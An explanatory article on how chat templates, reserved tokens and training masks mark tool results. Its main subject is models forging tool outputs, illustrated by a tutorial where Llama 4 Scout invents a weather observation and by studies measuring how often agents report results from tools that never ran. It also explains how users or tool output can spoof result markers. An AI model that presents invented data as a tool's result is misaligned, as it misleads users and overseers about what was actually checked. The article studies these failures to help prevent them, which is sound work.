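# Reserved role tokens and native function calling as barriers against forged tool results

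## How a tool result reaches a model, and what it means to forge one

Tool use, or function calling, lets a large language model draw on information and take actions beyond its own text. The model writes a request, other software carries it out, and the output comes back as more text for the model to read. Chat assistants look up the weather this way, and coding assistants read and edit files. The model is supposed to write only the requests and leave the results to the outside software, but it can write a result itself. For example, it can request the weather and then, before any weather service has run, write a temperature in the form a genuine response would have had. Such text is a forged tool result. Developers try to prevent forgery with vocabulary entries that ordinary text should never produce, training that discourages the model from writing results, rules that halt the model after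 a request, and programming interfaces that keep requests and results in separate records. Some of these barriers give guarantees, while others only make forgery less likely.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model extends a single sequence of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, often words or pieces of words. Given the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The serving software, which runs the model, picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Models trained to hold conversations still work this way, and Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* presents this as the key to understanding them.

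The developer's program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that labels whose text it is. The system role holds standing instructions, the user role holds what the person typed, and the assistant role holds what the model wrote. Tool use commonly adds a fourth role, tool, for results. Before the messages reach the model, a chat template (a rule for turning the list into one sequence) joins them end to end and puts markers between them. Many of the markers are reserved tokens, which are vocabulary entries kept for structure and not meant to arise from ordinary text. The model receives only the joined sequence, in which the roles appear only as markers.

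A template normally ends the sequence with the tokens that open an assistant message, and the model continues from there with a reply. Hugging Face warns that if the developer leaves those tokens out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. So nothing built into a model restricts it to writing assistant messages. It has learned what usually follows each role marker, including the assistant's.

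Tool calls travel in the same stream. In *Better Models*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) describes them as a crude kind of "in-band signalling", meaning that control signals share a channel with the content they control. The server combines the transcript, the instructions and the list of tools into one long prompt with marker tokens in it. When the model produces text in a format it learned in training, the software on the other side treats that text as an instruction to run something. Ronacher adds that unless the software restricts which tokens the model may produce, the model is only following a learned convention. Stopping after it writes a call is also a learned convention.

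### The weather in Tokyo, twice

A language model "cannot act; it can only produce text", as *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) puts it. The surrounding software, usually called the harness, reads the model's output, runs the tools and feeds the results back. It holds the functions' code and the addresses and passwords for outside services.

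The running example from here on is a user who asks for the weather in Tokyo. The steps follow the cycle in OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers:

1. The application sends the model the user's question together with a description of a tool, get_weather, which takes a location. The server writes the description into the system message, in a syntax the model knows from training.
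2. The model writes a call. It names get_weather and gives Tokyo as the location. Generation should end here.
3. The harness reads the call, checks it and runs the function, which returns 20 degrees and sunny.
4. The harness adds that output to the sequence as a tool result and sends the whole thing back to the model: tool description, question, call and result.
5. The model continues the longer sequence and tells the user that Tokyo is sunny, at 20 degrees.

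The model may not be running at all between steps 2 and 4, although developers often describe it as "waiting" for a tool. The application makes two separate requests, and the model's only information about the first when it handles the second is in the sequence the application sends. In the guide, each result also carries the identifier of the call it answers, so that software can match the two.

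One user of gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, asked it for the weather in Tokyo and posted the raw output. The model first wrote a private note that it needed the weather and should use get_weather. It then told the user its plan, as the system message had instructed. The call came last and consisted of a header addressed to the function, a short body giving the location in JSON (a plain-text notation for structured data), and a reserved token that closes a call. The model generated all three parts through the same next-token process, and only the markers separate one part from the next.

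In the forged version, the question and the call are the same, token for token, but the model keeps generating after the call. It produces whatever normally introduces a result, makes up the weather, such as 17 degrees with light rain, and then answers the user based on that. The harness may never have run get_weather, but the user sees a fluent reply with a specific temperature and has no reason to suspect anything.

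The two runs differ in where the tool result's tokens came from. In the honest run, the harness copied them from the function's output, while in the forged run, the serving software drew them from P, the model's distribution over next tokens. If the model wrote "20 degrees, sunny" after the correct marker, the two sequences could be identical. The model's next prediction would then be identical too, because it depends only on the tokens in the sequence.

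Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, a lesson in the company's course on agents, deliberately gets a model to forge a tool result. Asked about the weather in London, Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrote a correct call to get_weather, then an "Observation" that London was partly cloudy at 12°C and a final answer repeating it, although no function had run. The lesson then has the software stop generation just before the word "Observation:", run a stand-in function that returns "sunny with low temperatures", paste in that result and let the model resume. The second answer matches what the function returned. The two observations look alike apart from the weather, since both follow the same word and sit inside the assistant's own message.

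### Why the model writes on

For a model trained to predict the next token, a result is the natural thing to write after a tool call, because the training data includes tutorials, logs and transcripts in which somebody runs a command and the output follows on the next line. These documents seldom mark where one program's text ends and another's begins, so the model learns to continue from the command into the output. When the sequence ends in a call for Tokyo's weather, a plausible continuation is a weather report for Tokyo.

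The prompt can make forgery more likely. The instructions in the London lesson require the model to "ALWAYS" use a format that goes from question to thought to action to observation, and allow the cycle to repeat as often as needed. They describe the observation as "the source of truth" but never tell the model to leave that line for somebody else to write. Llama 4 Scout followed this format when it forged the weather report.

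In the text loop, the harness searches the model's ordinary text for a line such as "Action:" and inserts a line such as "Observation:" after it, with no special training or reserved tokens. This method originated in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a large model with a few human-written examples of alternating thoughts, actions and observations, while outside software such as a simple Wikipedia interface supplied the real observations. *ReAct* also fine-tuned smaller models on 3,000 such records to generate whole trajectories, including the observations, which in effect taught the models to write the tool's lines as well as their own.

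How often this goes wrong depends heavily on the harness. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran thirteen models in a text loop with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. He counted the runs in which no tool returned anything but the final answer still reported a tool's result or a completed action. The share ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5 percent for Hermes 3, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the second-highest share mentioned here, at 38.5 percent. These figures are lower bounds, because the automatic rule used to count the cases missed about a third of those that a language model judge flagged. Newer models have since replaced the ones he tested.

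The mechanism in Gurram's data is more durable than the rates. In 462 of the 469 proprietary-model runs with no executed tool call, the model wrote an action and a final answer in the same stretch of output. His harness had no rule to stop the model after the action, and it gave priority to the final answer whenever it found one, so the episode ended before the harness ran the action. Qwen2.5-14B issued calls in 61 percent of runs in this harness and in 93.5 percent under native function calling, where the model uses a format it was trained on and the server turns its output into structured call records. Better tools would not have helped much, because a tool has to run to improve an answer. When four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and then with real ones, the rate of confident answers without any successful call was 13.8 percent with simulated tools and 11.6 percent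 with real ones, a gap within the margin of error.

### What counts as a forged result

A forged tool result is text that the model wrote but that is presented as a tool's output.

A tool result is forged, in the sense used here, when text is presented as a tool's output but did not come from the tool. If the model makes up 20 degrees and sunny for Tokyo, the result is forged even if the weather happens to match, because the user has a guess in place of a measurement. The model need not intend to deceive, and can produce a forgery by blindly continuing a familiar pattern. A forgery also needs no marker of any kind, so "I checked, and it is 20 degrees" is one if nothing was checked. "Tokyo is usually around 20 degrees in May" is a claim from memory and may be perfectly good.

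Several other failures resemble this one, and researchers often put them all under the heading of hallucination.

Calling a tool that does not exist is a different failure from forging a tool result, though the two have similar names. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests for it by asking a model to use one tool while offering only another that cannot do the job. The model fails if it claims that the missing tool is available, tries to use it, invents a substitute or answers as if it had the tool's output. It passes if it acknowledges that the tool is unavailable. In the Tokyo example, the corresponding error would be a call to an undefined get_satellite_image function. The fault is in the request, and a harness can catch it by looking up the name in its list of tools. The two failures can combine if the model keeps writing after such a call and forges a result from the nonexistent tool.

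A model can also misreport a real result. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for detecting this, gives the example of a tool that returned "Gonzaga" and an answer that named "Miami". Its categories cover invented names, dates and amounts, commentary that goes beyond what the tool returned, and the omission of things it did return. In all of these cases, the conversation contains a genuine tool response, so anyone can find the mistake by comparing the answer with it. A forged result can't be checked this way because there is no genuine result to compare it with.

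*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studies a borderline case, in which a well-formed call reaches the tool but the tool returns nothing usable. Each question asks for an exact value that only the tool could supply, and some models state a value anyway. The tool did run, and its empty or broken output is in the sequence. The answer still counts as forged if the model presents the value as the tool's reading, but not if it offers the value as its own estimate.

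Outsiders can also supply fake results through a malicious tool of the kind *ContextLeak* (2026) examines, whose response enters the model's context like any other. In this case, the model is deceived by text it did not write. A record showing that the harness ran the tool and inserted its output would be accurate, but it would not help detect the deception.

### Four questions about a barrier

People who call reserved tokens or function-calling interfaces "a barrier" against forged results tend to conflate several properties. A system can have any one of these properties without the rest, so each is worth considering separately.

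1. Can outside text imitate the result marker? A user, or the author of a web page that a tool fetches, may type the characters that introduce a tool result. If the marker is a plain word such as "Observation:", anyone can type it. If it is a reserved token, the software can refuse to turn typed characters into that token. Such a refusal restrains outsiders and leaves the model untouched, because the model picks entries from the vocabulary directly and types nothing.

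2. Will the model write the marker? The answer is a probability, and training can make it very small. A small probability is still not a prohibition. The standard final step in computing P gives every entry in the vocabulary some chance above zero, reserved tokens included, unless the serving software blocks the entry outright.

3. Does generation stop after a call? This depends on the settings of the serving software more than on the model. A model with a strong habit of writing its own results does no harm of this kind if the software always cuts it off at the end of the call, and a far better model can run on past the call if somebody leaves the closing token out of a configuration file. A stop at the call does nothing, however, about a model that never writes a call and reports the weather regardless.

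4. Can the application tell who wrote a result? The harness knows which functions it ran and what they returned, and it can keep that knowledge somewhere the model cannot write. Whether anything downstream consults it is another matter. In the London lesson, the software pastes the genuine output into the assistant's message as plain text. Anyone who later opens that conversation finds a call, an observation and an answer in one unbroken stretch, and would have to go back to the program that ran the function, if it kept a log, to learn which of the lines the model wrote.

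## Reserved tokens, text tags and user messages as ways to mark a result

In the London lesson, the word "Observation:" introduced both the genuine result and the forged one, and the model, the user and the harness could each have written it. Many newer formats use marks that fewer parties can produce. Some begin a tool result with a reserved token that has no spelling in ordinary text. Others wrap the result in a tag made of ordinary characters or put it in a message with the user's role, and a format may combine these methods. The choice of method largely determines who can forge a tool result.

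### Markers with and without a spelling

A tokenizer converts text into token numbers for the model to read, and converts the model's output numbers back into text. A marker made of ordinary characters goes through this conversion along with the text around it, but a marker that exists only as a number skips it.

*Control Tokens*, a page in Mistral's documentation, shows both designs. With Mistral's first tokenizer, the software put [INST] before each user message and [/INST] after it, then encoded the markers and the message together. The tokenizer might split each marker into about three tokens: a bracket, the word and another bracket. If a user typed both markers into the middle of "Hello, how are you?", the tokenizer produced the same tokens, and the model read them as message boundaries that the developer had never put there. Mistral points out that nothing stops a user from doing this,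 and it breaks the template completely.

All of Mistral's later tokenizers use control tokens, the company's name for reserved tokens. Mistral adds them to the model's vocabulary at the fine-tuning stage, so they are absent from its earlier training, and gives them numbers but no text form. The software encodes each message separately and inserts these numbers between the encoded pieces. The documentation shows control tokens as bracketed text to make its examples readable, but the tokenizer never reads that text.

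The security gain is easy to state exactly. Let O be the ordinary entries in the vocabulary and C the control entries, with no entry in both. The encoder is a function from strings to sequences of members of O. For any string s that a user sends, encode(s) therefore contains no member of C, and the sequence

opening marker, encode(s), closing marker

contains exactly one opening marker and one closing marker. This holds for every possible s, including one from an attacker who has studied the format, and it doesn't depend on training. The sampler, which picks the model's next token, is under no such restriction. It draws from P, which covers O and C together.

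Control tokens also save space and avoid what Mistral describes as boundary problems. For example, a model that has always seen "https" as one token may predict badly after "http" followed by a separate "s". Markers spelled as text can similarly merge with neighbouring characters. A control token can't, because it is inserted as a number between strings that have already been encoded.

### The Tokyo exchange in control tokens

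Mistral's *Tool Calling* applies the same design to tools. Two control tokens enclose the list of available tools, one opens a call, and two more enclose a result. The documentation works through a calculator that adds 2 and 2. With the weather tool in its place, the sequence in Mistral's V3 format is:

1. The software writes the description of get_weather between the two tokens for available tools.
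2. The software adds the question about Tokyo between the two tokens for a user message.
3. The model writes the call token, then `[{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Tokyo"}, "id": "VvvODy9mT"}]`, then the token that ends a reply.
4. The harness runs the function and adds the result-opening token, then `{"content": "20 degrees, sunny", "call_id": "VvvODy9mT"}`, then the result-closing token.
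5. The model writes the answer and ends it with the same token that ended the call.

In the previous version, V2, the result was a list that repeated the tool's name. V3 drops the name and uses the identifier to connect the result to its call.

This sequence has no token that marks the start of the assistant's text. The call begins directly after the token that closes the question, and the answer begins directly after the token that closes the result. The model has to infer whose text comes next from the most recent control token.

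The design also stops text inside a result from closing it early. Suppose a weather service, maliciously or by accident, returns the characters that the documentation prints for the closing marker. The harness passes the service's output through the encoder, which can't produce the closing token, so the output remains inside the result. A developer who builds the whole prompt as a string, using the markers as printed in the documentation, doesn't get this protection.

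### What developers mean by "special"

Developers call a token special for three different reasons, and only one of them has much to do with security.

Sometimes "reserved" means that the marker is a single vocabulary entry. This makes the marker short and keeps it from splitting in unexpected places. It doesn't limit who can produce the marker, because a tokenizer may convert typed characters into the same entry.

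At other times they mean that the software hides the token when it converts output to text. Google's *Function calling with Gemma 4* uses this setting both ways in one script. The script prompts a small model from Gemma 4, a 2026 family that anyone can download, for the weather in Tokyo. When the model replies with a call, the script decodes the reply with hiding off, so the call markers stay in the text. A search pattern then finds the function's name and arguments between the markers. The stand-in function returns 15 degrees and sunny, and the script decodes the model's final answer with hiding on, so the user sees a sentence without markers. If the script had also hidden special tokens at the earlier step, the pattern would have found no markers, and the harness would have treated the reply as containing no call.

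This probably explains an otherwise puzzling request about a tool-use model from the chip company Groq. In *Remove `tool_call` from special tokens*, mgrella proposed deleting the opening and closing tool_call tags from the model's list of special tokens while keeping others, such as the tag for the list of tools. mgrella gave no reason, but most likely wanted the tags to appear in decoded text, because a harness that looks for calls there would fail if the decoder had already removed them. The change affects only the list, not the vocabulary, so each tag could remain a single token after losing its special status.

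The third meaning is that the tokenizer never produces the token from input text. This stops a user or a web page from imitating a result marker, and Mistral's encoder has this property by construction. Other formats may reserve tokens without this protection. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes the model's control tokens as reserved in its tokenizer, but the Tokyo script writes the whole conversation, including the markers, as one string before tokenizing it. This can work only if the tokenizer converts the spelled-out markers into their reserved numbers. It then can't distinguish a marker that the template added from the same characters in a user's message. An application built this way needs to remove or alter such characters in the message before it assembles the string.

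Refusal can vary between the parts of a single message. OpenAI's Harmony format, which its gpt-oss models use, has a reserved token that may precede the data type of a call. In a discussion on the gpt-oss-120b page, an OpenAI employee explained that developers who build messages by hand must type that token's spelling into the content-type field, and the software then converts it to the real token. This is harmless while only the developer fills in the field, but letting a user's text reach it would be a mistake.

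### How different models write the result

Llama 3.1 places a role name between two reserved tokens at the start of every message. Tool results have their own role, which Meta's *Llama 3.1* lists as "ipython" and explains as meaning "tool". The role name is an ordinary word, so a user message and a tool result open with the same reserved tokens and differ only in the word between them. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists the corresponding role for Llama 4 as "tool", but the template still uses "ipython".

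Llama 3.1 marks calls less consistently than results. A reserved token introduces calls to the built-in search and mathematics tools, but a call to a tool that the developer described in JSON can be bare JSON in the assistant's message. An answer can still misreport a correctly marked result. In Meta's weather example, the tool returns a forecast for San Francisco, but the sample answer attributes it to Menlo Park.

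Harmony goes further by making each tool the author of its results. OpenAI (2025) trained the gpt-oss models on this format and warns that they do not work correctly without it. A message opens with a reserved start token and a header that names its author. For the Tokyo result, the author is functions.get_weather, and the header addresses the message to the assistant. The author's name is weaker evidence than it appears, because the template published with gpt-oss-120b copies the name from the most recent call and assumes that each message contains at most one call.

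Contributors to the discussion of that template also found that the template, the Harmony library and the published guide disagreed in places. For example, the guide kept the token that ends a final answer when adding that answer to the conversation history. The OpenAI employee replied that only the model should write that token, and that the history should use the ordinary end-of-message token instead. The tokens a model writes can therefore differ slightly from those it later reads as its own message.

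Alibaba's Qwen3 models follow a convention associated with the Hermes models, in which tool_response tags surround the result. Qwen3's template puts the tagged result inside a user message. The developer may never notice, because the application gives the result a different role. In Qwen's guide to function calling, that role is "function" with the Qwen-Agent library and "tool" with vLLM, a program for serving models. A result can therefore have the role "tool" in the application's records but "user" in the sequence the model reads. The guide recommends the Hermes convention for Qwen3 but cautions that a model may depart from the protocol even with the right template.

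DeepSeek-V4, another 2026 family, marks calls with a reserved token but results only with text. The DeepSeek documentation lists the reserved token, called DSML, which appears in every tag of a call. Results get only a tool_result tag inside a user message, and that tag is not in the list of special tokens. vLLM's *deepseek v4 encoding* also merges tool messages into user messages. The preceding version marked results with a plain-text result tag, as vLLM's *deepseek v32 encoding* shows. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* presents the dedicated token as part of the new scheme for calls. The token makes a call easier to recognise in the model's output, but the harness still writes results as text that anyone could type.

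Gemma 4 does nearly the reverse, marking tool results with reserved opening and closing tokens but placing them in the model's own turn. Another reserved token serves as a quotation mark, so that brackets and commas within a value are not mistaken for structure. In Google's example, the model writes the call, closes it, and then writes the token that opens a result. The application adds the tool's output and the closing token, and the model continues the same turn. The call, result and answer all end up in one assistant message. The tutorial's closing summary mentions a "specific tool role", but its code never uses one.

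In Gemma 4, the result marker can't show that the harness has taken over, because the model writes the marker itself in every genuine tool call. Preventing forged results therefore depends on the software stopping generation at the marker. For this reason, aldehir's *common : add gemma 4 specialized parser* made llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, treat the marker as an end-of-generation token.

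The makers' guides for Gemini and Claude show what the application sends, but not the tokens that the server builds from it. In Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, the application returns a result as a function-response part inside a message with the role "user". In Google's 2026 Interactions interface, a result is instead a separate function_result step with no role, and a person's message is a user_input step, according to the version of the guide for that interface.

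Claude's interface still returns tool results in the user role. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* contrasts this with interfaces that have special roles such as "tool" or "function", and the Anthropic guide from November still tells developers to put a tool_result block in a user message. Claude's first tool format, described in Anthropic's *Legacy tool use*, was much closer to a text loop. The application searched the model's text for a call and pasted the output back between function_results tags. Anthropic urged developers to move to the structured format, which it called more reliable.

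The table shows the Tokyo result in each format. The last column lists the reserved tokens that a model would have to write, beyond those in its normal output, to copy a genuine result exactly and continue to an answer. This column assumes that nothing stops generation after the call.

| Format | How the Tokyo result looks | Message that contains it | Extra reserved tokens needed to copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
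| Mistral V3 | `{"content": "20 degrees, sunny", "call_id": "VvvODy9mT"}` between two control tokens | None; it stands between the call and the answer | The two that enclose a result |
| Llama 3.1 | `ipython` between two header tokens, then `{"output": "20 degrees, sunny"}` | Its own | The two that enclose a role name |
| Harmony (gpt-oss) | A start token and a header naming `functions.get_weather`, then `{"temperature": 20, "weather": "sunny"}` | Its own | None |
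| Qwen3 and Hermes | The same JSON between tool_response tags | Often a user message | The one that opens a message |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | The same JSON between tool_result tags | A user message | At least those that introduce the user and the assistant |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | `response:get_weather{temperature:20,weather:sunny}` between two reserved tokens, with two more as quotation marks around "sunny" | The model's own | The one that closes a result |
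| Gemini, generateContent interface | A function-response part containing the output | A user message | Not shown in the guide |
| Gemini, Interactions interface (2026) | A function_result step with the output and the call's identifier | None; the step has no role | Not shown in the guide |
| Claude | A tool_result block containing `"20 degrees, sunny"` | A user message | Not shown in the guide |
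| Text loop | `Observation: 20 degrees, sunny` | The model's own | None |

### Who can copy a marker

Mistral's encoder guarantees only that outsiders can't insert the reserved token itself. An attacker can still type text that looks like a marker to a human reader, and a model might respond to the resemblance even though the tokens are different.

Text tags need escaping, which means altering any characters in the content that would otherwise count as part of the structure. A Go library for DeepSeek-V4, documented on pkg.go.dev, escapes only the closing tool_result tag in a tool's output. This prevents a fetched web page from ending its own result and continuing as though the user were speaking. The library does not alter text that looks like a control token, which is safe only if the tokenizer does not convert that text into a real control token. Because DeepSeek-V4's results carry neither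 a tool name nor an identifier, the model has to match them to calls by their order.

Escaping a tool's output does not stop a user from forging a result. DeepSeek-V4 puts genuine results in user messages, so a user can type a complete tool_result block about Tokyo where a genuine one would appear. Unless the application also escapes user text, the forged block will have the same tokens as a genuine one. The model could notice that no call came before it, but could not identify the forgery from the block alone. Mistral's encoder prevents this imitation without any escaping.

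None of these ways to mark a result prevents the model itself from forging one, because the model picks token numbers directly. The format only determines how many unusual choices the model would have to make to produce a perfect copy.

By that measure, Harmony is closer to a text loop than you might expect from its many reserved tokens. In the Tokyo output, gpt-oss-120b wrote the start token each time it moved on to a new message. To forge a result, it would write the same token and then name functions.get_weather as the author instead of the assistant. The author's name is ordinary text, so forging a result requires no reserved token that the model does not already use.

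DeepSeek-V4 marks tool results with a text tag, but a forged result can still be detectable. If the model writes a tool_result block in the middle of its own reply, the block may match a genuine one, but the reserved token that introduces a user message will be missing in front of it. Software can detect this by checking the whole sequence, but not by searching only for the tag. A person who reads the conversation with special tokens hidden can't detect it either.

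In a text loop, a forged observation can match a genuine one token for token, which leaves nothing to check. There is a minor exception, because a tokenizer can often divide a string in several ways. A model might write "20 degrees" with different tokens from the ones the encoder would choose, and anyone who kept the original token IDs could notice. That evidence is lost once the harness saves the reply as text and encodes it again for the next request.

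### Results under the user's role

Filing a weather report under the user's role seems odd, since the user did not write it, unless "user" means everything the application sends and "assistant" means everything the model produces. A genuine result then never shares a role with the model's own writing, so the two are more clearly separated than in Gemma 4's single assistant message. However, the role no longer distinguishes a person from a tool, so the model has to rely on the type of block or on whatever tokens the server produces from it.

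Some developers think Gemini is wrong to give function results the user role. In *Function call response should not have a user role*, a post on Google's developer forum, beetroit complained that this made the model reply to itself. beetroit had given Gemini 2.0 Flash one tool for thinking and another for sending messages, and reported that it kept inventing things and chatting with itself inside the tool history. A reply on the forum defended the user role as a way to preserve the context of the conversation, but also said that the model treats such a message as input from the user, which is roughly what beetroit had objected to.

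Another developer in the same thread described a model that made several calls at once and received the results under the user's role. In its visible reasoning, the model then wrote that the user had confirmed the task was complete. It repeated the calls, the application ran them again, and the cycle continued. The developer had tried the role "tool", but the interface rejected it.

These are anecdotes about older models. Neither developer compared the same task under two roles, and a bug in either application could have caused similar loops. The reasoning the second developer quoted does fit the explanation, because the model attributed the tool's output to the user. Controlled experiments are needed to determine whether models generally pay attention to role labels.

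In *Step 4 is Missing*, Cyleux pointed out that the template for Command R, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, had no step for putting tool results back into the conversation. An application that followed the template would run the tool, get an answer from the model and save only the answer. On the next turn, the model would read a history in which it had apparently answered without a tool result. Cyleux reported that after a couple of such turns the model stopped calling tools and readily made up its answers.

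Cyleux gave no measurements, and the discussion ended without a solution, but the explanation is plausible. The application omitted the tool results from the history, leaving questions followed immediately by confident answers. Although those answers had been based on real results, they gave the model examples of how to answer without them.

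## Why a model seldom writes the result marker, and why it still can

A model learns what probability to give the result marker mostly during fine-tuning, when developers train an already capable model on recorded conversations. They usually exclude tool results from what the model learns to predict, so it rarely writes the marker. But this effect is weakest just after a call, where a forged result would begin, and some formats require the model to write the marker in normal use.

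### The loss and its mask

Fine-tuning software takes a recorded conversation as a sequence of tokens x₁ to x_T. At each position it compares the model's prediction with the token that came next in the record. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

L = − Σₜ mₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The mask value mₜ is 1 for tokens the model should learn to write and 0 for all others. The model still uses tokens with mₜ = 0 to predict later tokens, so it can learn to base an answer on a tool result without learning to write the result.

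To predict a token, the model first computes a score, or logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where z_k is the logit of token k. The gradient of the loss at position t with respect to that logit is

mₜ (p_k − y_k)

where y_k is 1 if k is the token in the record, called the target, and 0 otherwise. Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient. At a position with mask value 1, the target's logit rises in proportion to 1 − p_k, and every other logit falls in proportion to its own probability.

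A result marker that is never a target therefore gets a downward push at every trained position. The push shrinks as the marker's probability falls, from 0.01 at a probability of 1 percent to 0.000001 at one in a million.

A simplified case shows how training lowers the marker's probability more and more slowly. Suppose the marker and the correct token are the only two candidates, and training adjusts their logits directly with a step size of 1. After n steps the marker's probability is roughly 1/(2n), so it takes about 500 steps to reach one in a thousand and about 500,000 to reach one in a million. These step counts don't transfer to real models, because real training changes weights that all positions share and common optimisers rescale the gradients. But in real models too, the softmax never outputs exactly zero for a finite logit.

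When a rare marker is the target at a trained position, its gradient is p − 1, or almost −1. If the marker's probability is one in a million, one such example pushes it up about a million times as hard as an ordinary example pushes it down.

### The position after a finished call

The table applies this to a record of the Tokyo exchange in Mistral's format, with the mask that developers normally use.

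| Next token in the record | Mask value | Direct effect on the result marker |
|---|---|---|
| The user's question | 0 | None |
| The call, including the token that ends it | 1 | A fall in proportion to its probability |
| The result marker | 0 | None |
| The result's contents and closing token | 0 | None |
| The answer | 1 | A fall in proportion to its probability |

The model learns to write the call and end it. The loss ignores its prediction of what comes next, so that prediction depends on patterns from earlier training text, where output often followed commands, and on whatever carries over from the trained positions. This carryover probably makes the result marker less likely, but it does little to prevent a forged result, such as a plausible temperature.

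The gap is harmless as long as the software stops sampling at the end of the call. A user on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b page found that the model's published settings omitted the call-closing token from the list of stop tokens. The model then kept generating and, the user wrote, "kind of goes off the rails". The user didn't post the output, so this shows that the model can keep generating after a call, but not that it forged a result.

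Without the mask, the model would learn to write the marker after every call, followed by a result. *ReAct*'s fine-tuned models learned the equivalent in plain text, since their training records included the observations. Even a few unmasked results could matter, because each would raise the marker's probability after a call, and the correctly masked records, which provide no training signal at that position, would not directly counteract this.

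Common training libraries exclude tool results from the loss by default. NVIDIA's recipe for fine-tuning agents counts only assistant and tool-call tokens. Swift, another training library, also leaves out tool responses, and its *Agent Support* documentation compares them to user messages.

XTuner's *Chat Template Description* describes a stricter default for gpt-oss, in which only the last assistant message contributes to the loss. If the Tokyo record stores the call and the answer as separate messages, only the answer contributes. A developer who fine-tunes this way avoids training the model to write results, but also doesn't train it further to end a call. One setting restores the loss on earlier assistant messages.

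In reinforcement learning, the model instead attempts tasks, and training changes the probability of the tokens it chose according to how well each attempt scored. In a simple version, the gradient on a logit is A(p_k − c_k), where A is positive if the attempt scored better than expected and negative if it scored worse, and c_k is 1 for the token the model chose. This calculation excludes genuine results because the harness wrote them.

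Reinforcement learning trains on a forged result because the model chose its tokens. If a lucky guess about Tokyo's weather earns a good score, training makes both the marker and the guess more likely. After a bad attempt, training lowers the probability of the chosen tokens, which slightly raises the probability of the others, including the marker if the model did not write it. Only supervised fine-tuning therefore steadily lowers the marker's probability. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes teaching the models to use tools through reinforcement learning similar to that used for o3. Whether such training discourages forgery depends on whether the scoring penalises it.

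### A model that has to write the marker

GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, has a result marker called the observation token. A GLM tokenizer file on Hugging Face lists it as a special token alongside the system, user and assistant tokens. GLM's assistant messages have no closing token, so the model ends each one by writing the token that opens the next message. After a tool call, the model therefore writes the observation token itself.

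The usual mask assigns the next message's role marker to the tool message and excludes it from the loss, so the model never learns to stop. *feat(glm): make next-message role marker trainable after assistant turns* (hallerite, 2026) describes this problem in a library that Prime Intellect uses to prepare training text. A fine-tuned GLM-Air model wrote between 50 and 283 calls in a single turn while working on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. More than a quarter of its turns contained more than one call. It attempted each problem twice and solved 25 percent.

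The largest burst in a run had a median of 35 calls when the model solved the problem and 55 when it failed. hallerite noted the correlation, though harder problems could also have caused longer bursts. The bursts themselves probably occurred because another call is a natural way to continue after a call, and only the last assistant message in each training conversation included a signal to stop.

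The fix left the text of the training records unchanged and turned on the loss for the token that opens the next message. After a call, that token is the observation token, so training now raises its probability almost as strongly as it can. hallerite expected retraining to reduce repeated calls and raise the score, but merged the change without reporting a new run.

GLM thus reverses the usual aim of training, because a well-trained GLM model writes the result marker after every call. The software prevents a forged result by stopping generation at that marker. If it doesn't, the model continues writing where the tool's output belongs.

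The same change handles reinforcement learning separately. When the model fails to write the observation token, the harness adds it and records that the model did not choose it. Without this record, training could reward or punish the model for a token the harness added.

Prime Intellect's library also has an optional mode that trains the model to predict the contents of tool results, but not the marker that introduces them. Learning to predict a tool's output may be useful, but a model also needs that skill to forge a convincing result.

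### One in a million

Suppose that every token a model writes has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being the result marker. The chance that a run of 50,000 tokens contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^50,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.05) ≈ 4.9 percent

A long agent run can easily reach that length. A thousand such runs would contain about 50 markers, so a developer who ran only a few might never see one.

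The rate is an assumption, and nobody appears to have published a measured one. For comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so if all were equally likely, each would have a chance of about five in a million. Training could make an unused marker far less likely than that. At one in a billion, the chance of the marker appearing in the same 50,000 tokens falls to 0.005 percent.

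The assumption that the chance is the same everywhere is less realistic. A marker might be practically impossible in the middle of an answer but have a 5 percent chance after one unusual call. The total risk for the run would be about the same as with an even chance, but many samplers would treat the two cases differently. For example, the settings for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on Ollama, a service for running models locally, keep only the 64 most likely tokens at each step, then narrow these to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least 95 percent.

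A one-in-a-million token would almost never pass both filters, but a marker with a 20 percent chance after a call would pass if it were the second most likely token. So common sampling settings remove most of the background risk, but not the risk at positions where the model tends to write a result. A developer measuring how often a model writes the marker would learn more from many samples taken just after a call than from a long stretch of ordinary text.

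### Harmony's start token

The description "trained never to write the marker" fits Harmony poorly, because gpt-oss opens each new message with the same start token that opens a genuine result. In the weather example in OpenAI's model card, the software supplies the start token at the end of the prompt, and the model writes the next one itself, between its private note and the tool call.

The token numbers in OpenAI's Harmony guide confirm this. In a sample of model output, the start token (200006) comes between the token that ends one message and the word "assistant" that opens the next. The model card also states that special tokens mark the boundaries of messages and ordinary keywords name their authors and recipients.

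Training must therefore make the start token likely whenever the model has finished one message and has another to write. Protection against forgery then depends on the next token, which should be "assistant" rather than "functions".

So training directly opposes the forged header at only one position per message, whereas it lowers the probability of a dedicated result marker at every trained token. The model also writes the word "functions" in the header of every call, to name the recipient. To forge a result, gpt-oss would only have to put that familiar word in the wrong place. Whether it does so more often than a model with a dedicated marker is an open question.

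### Banning a token outright

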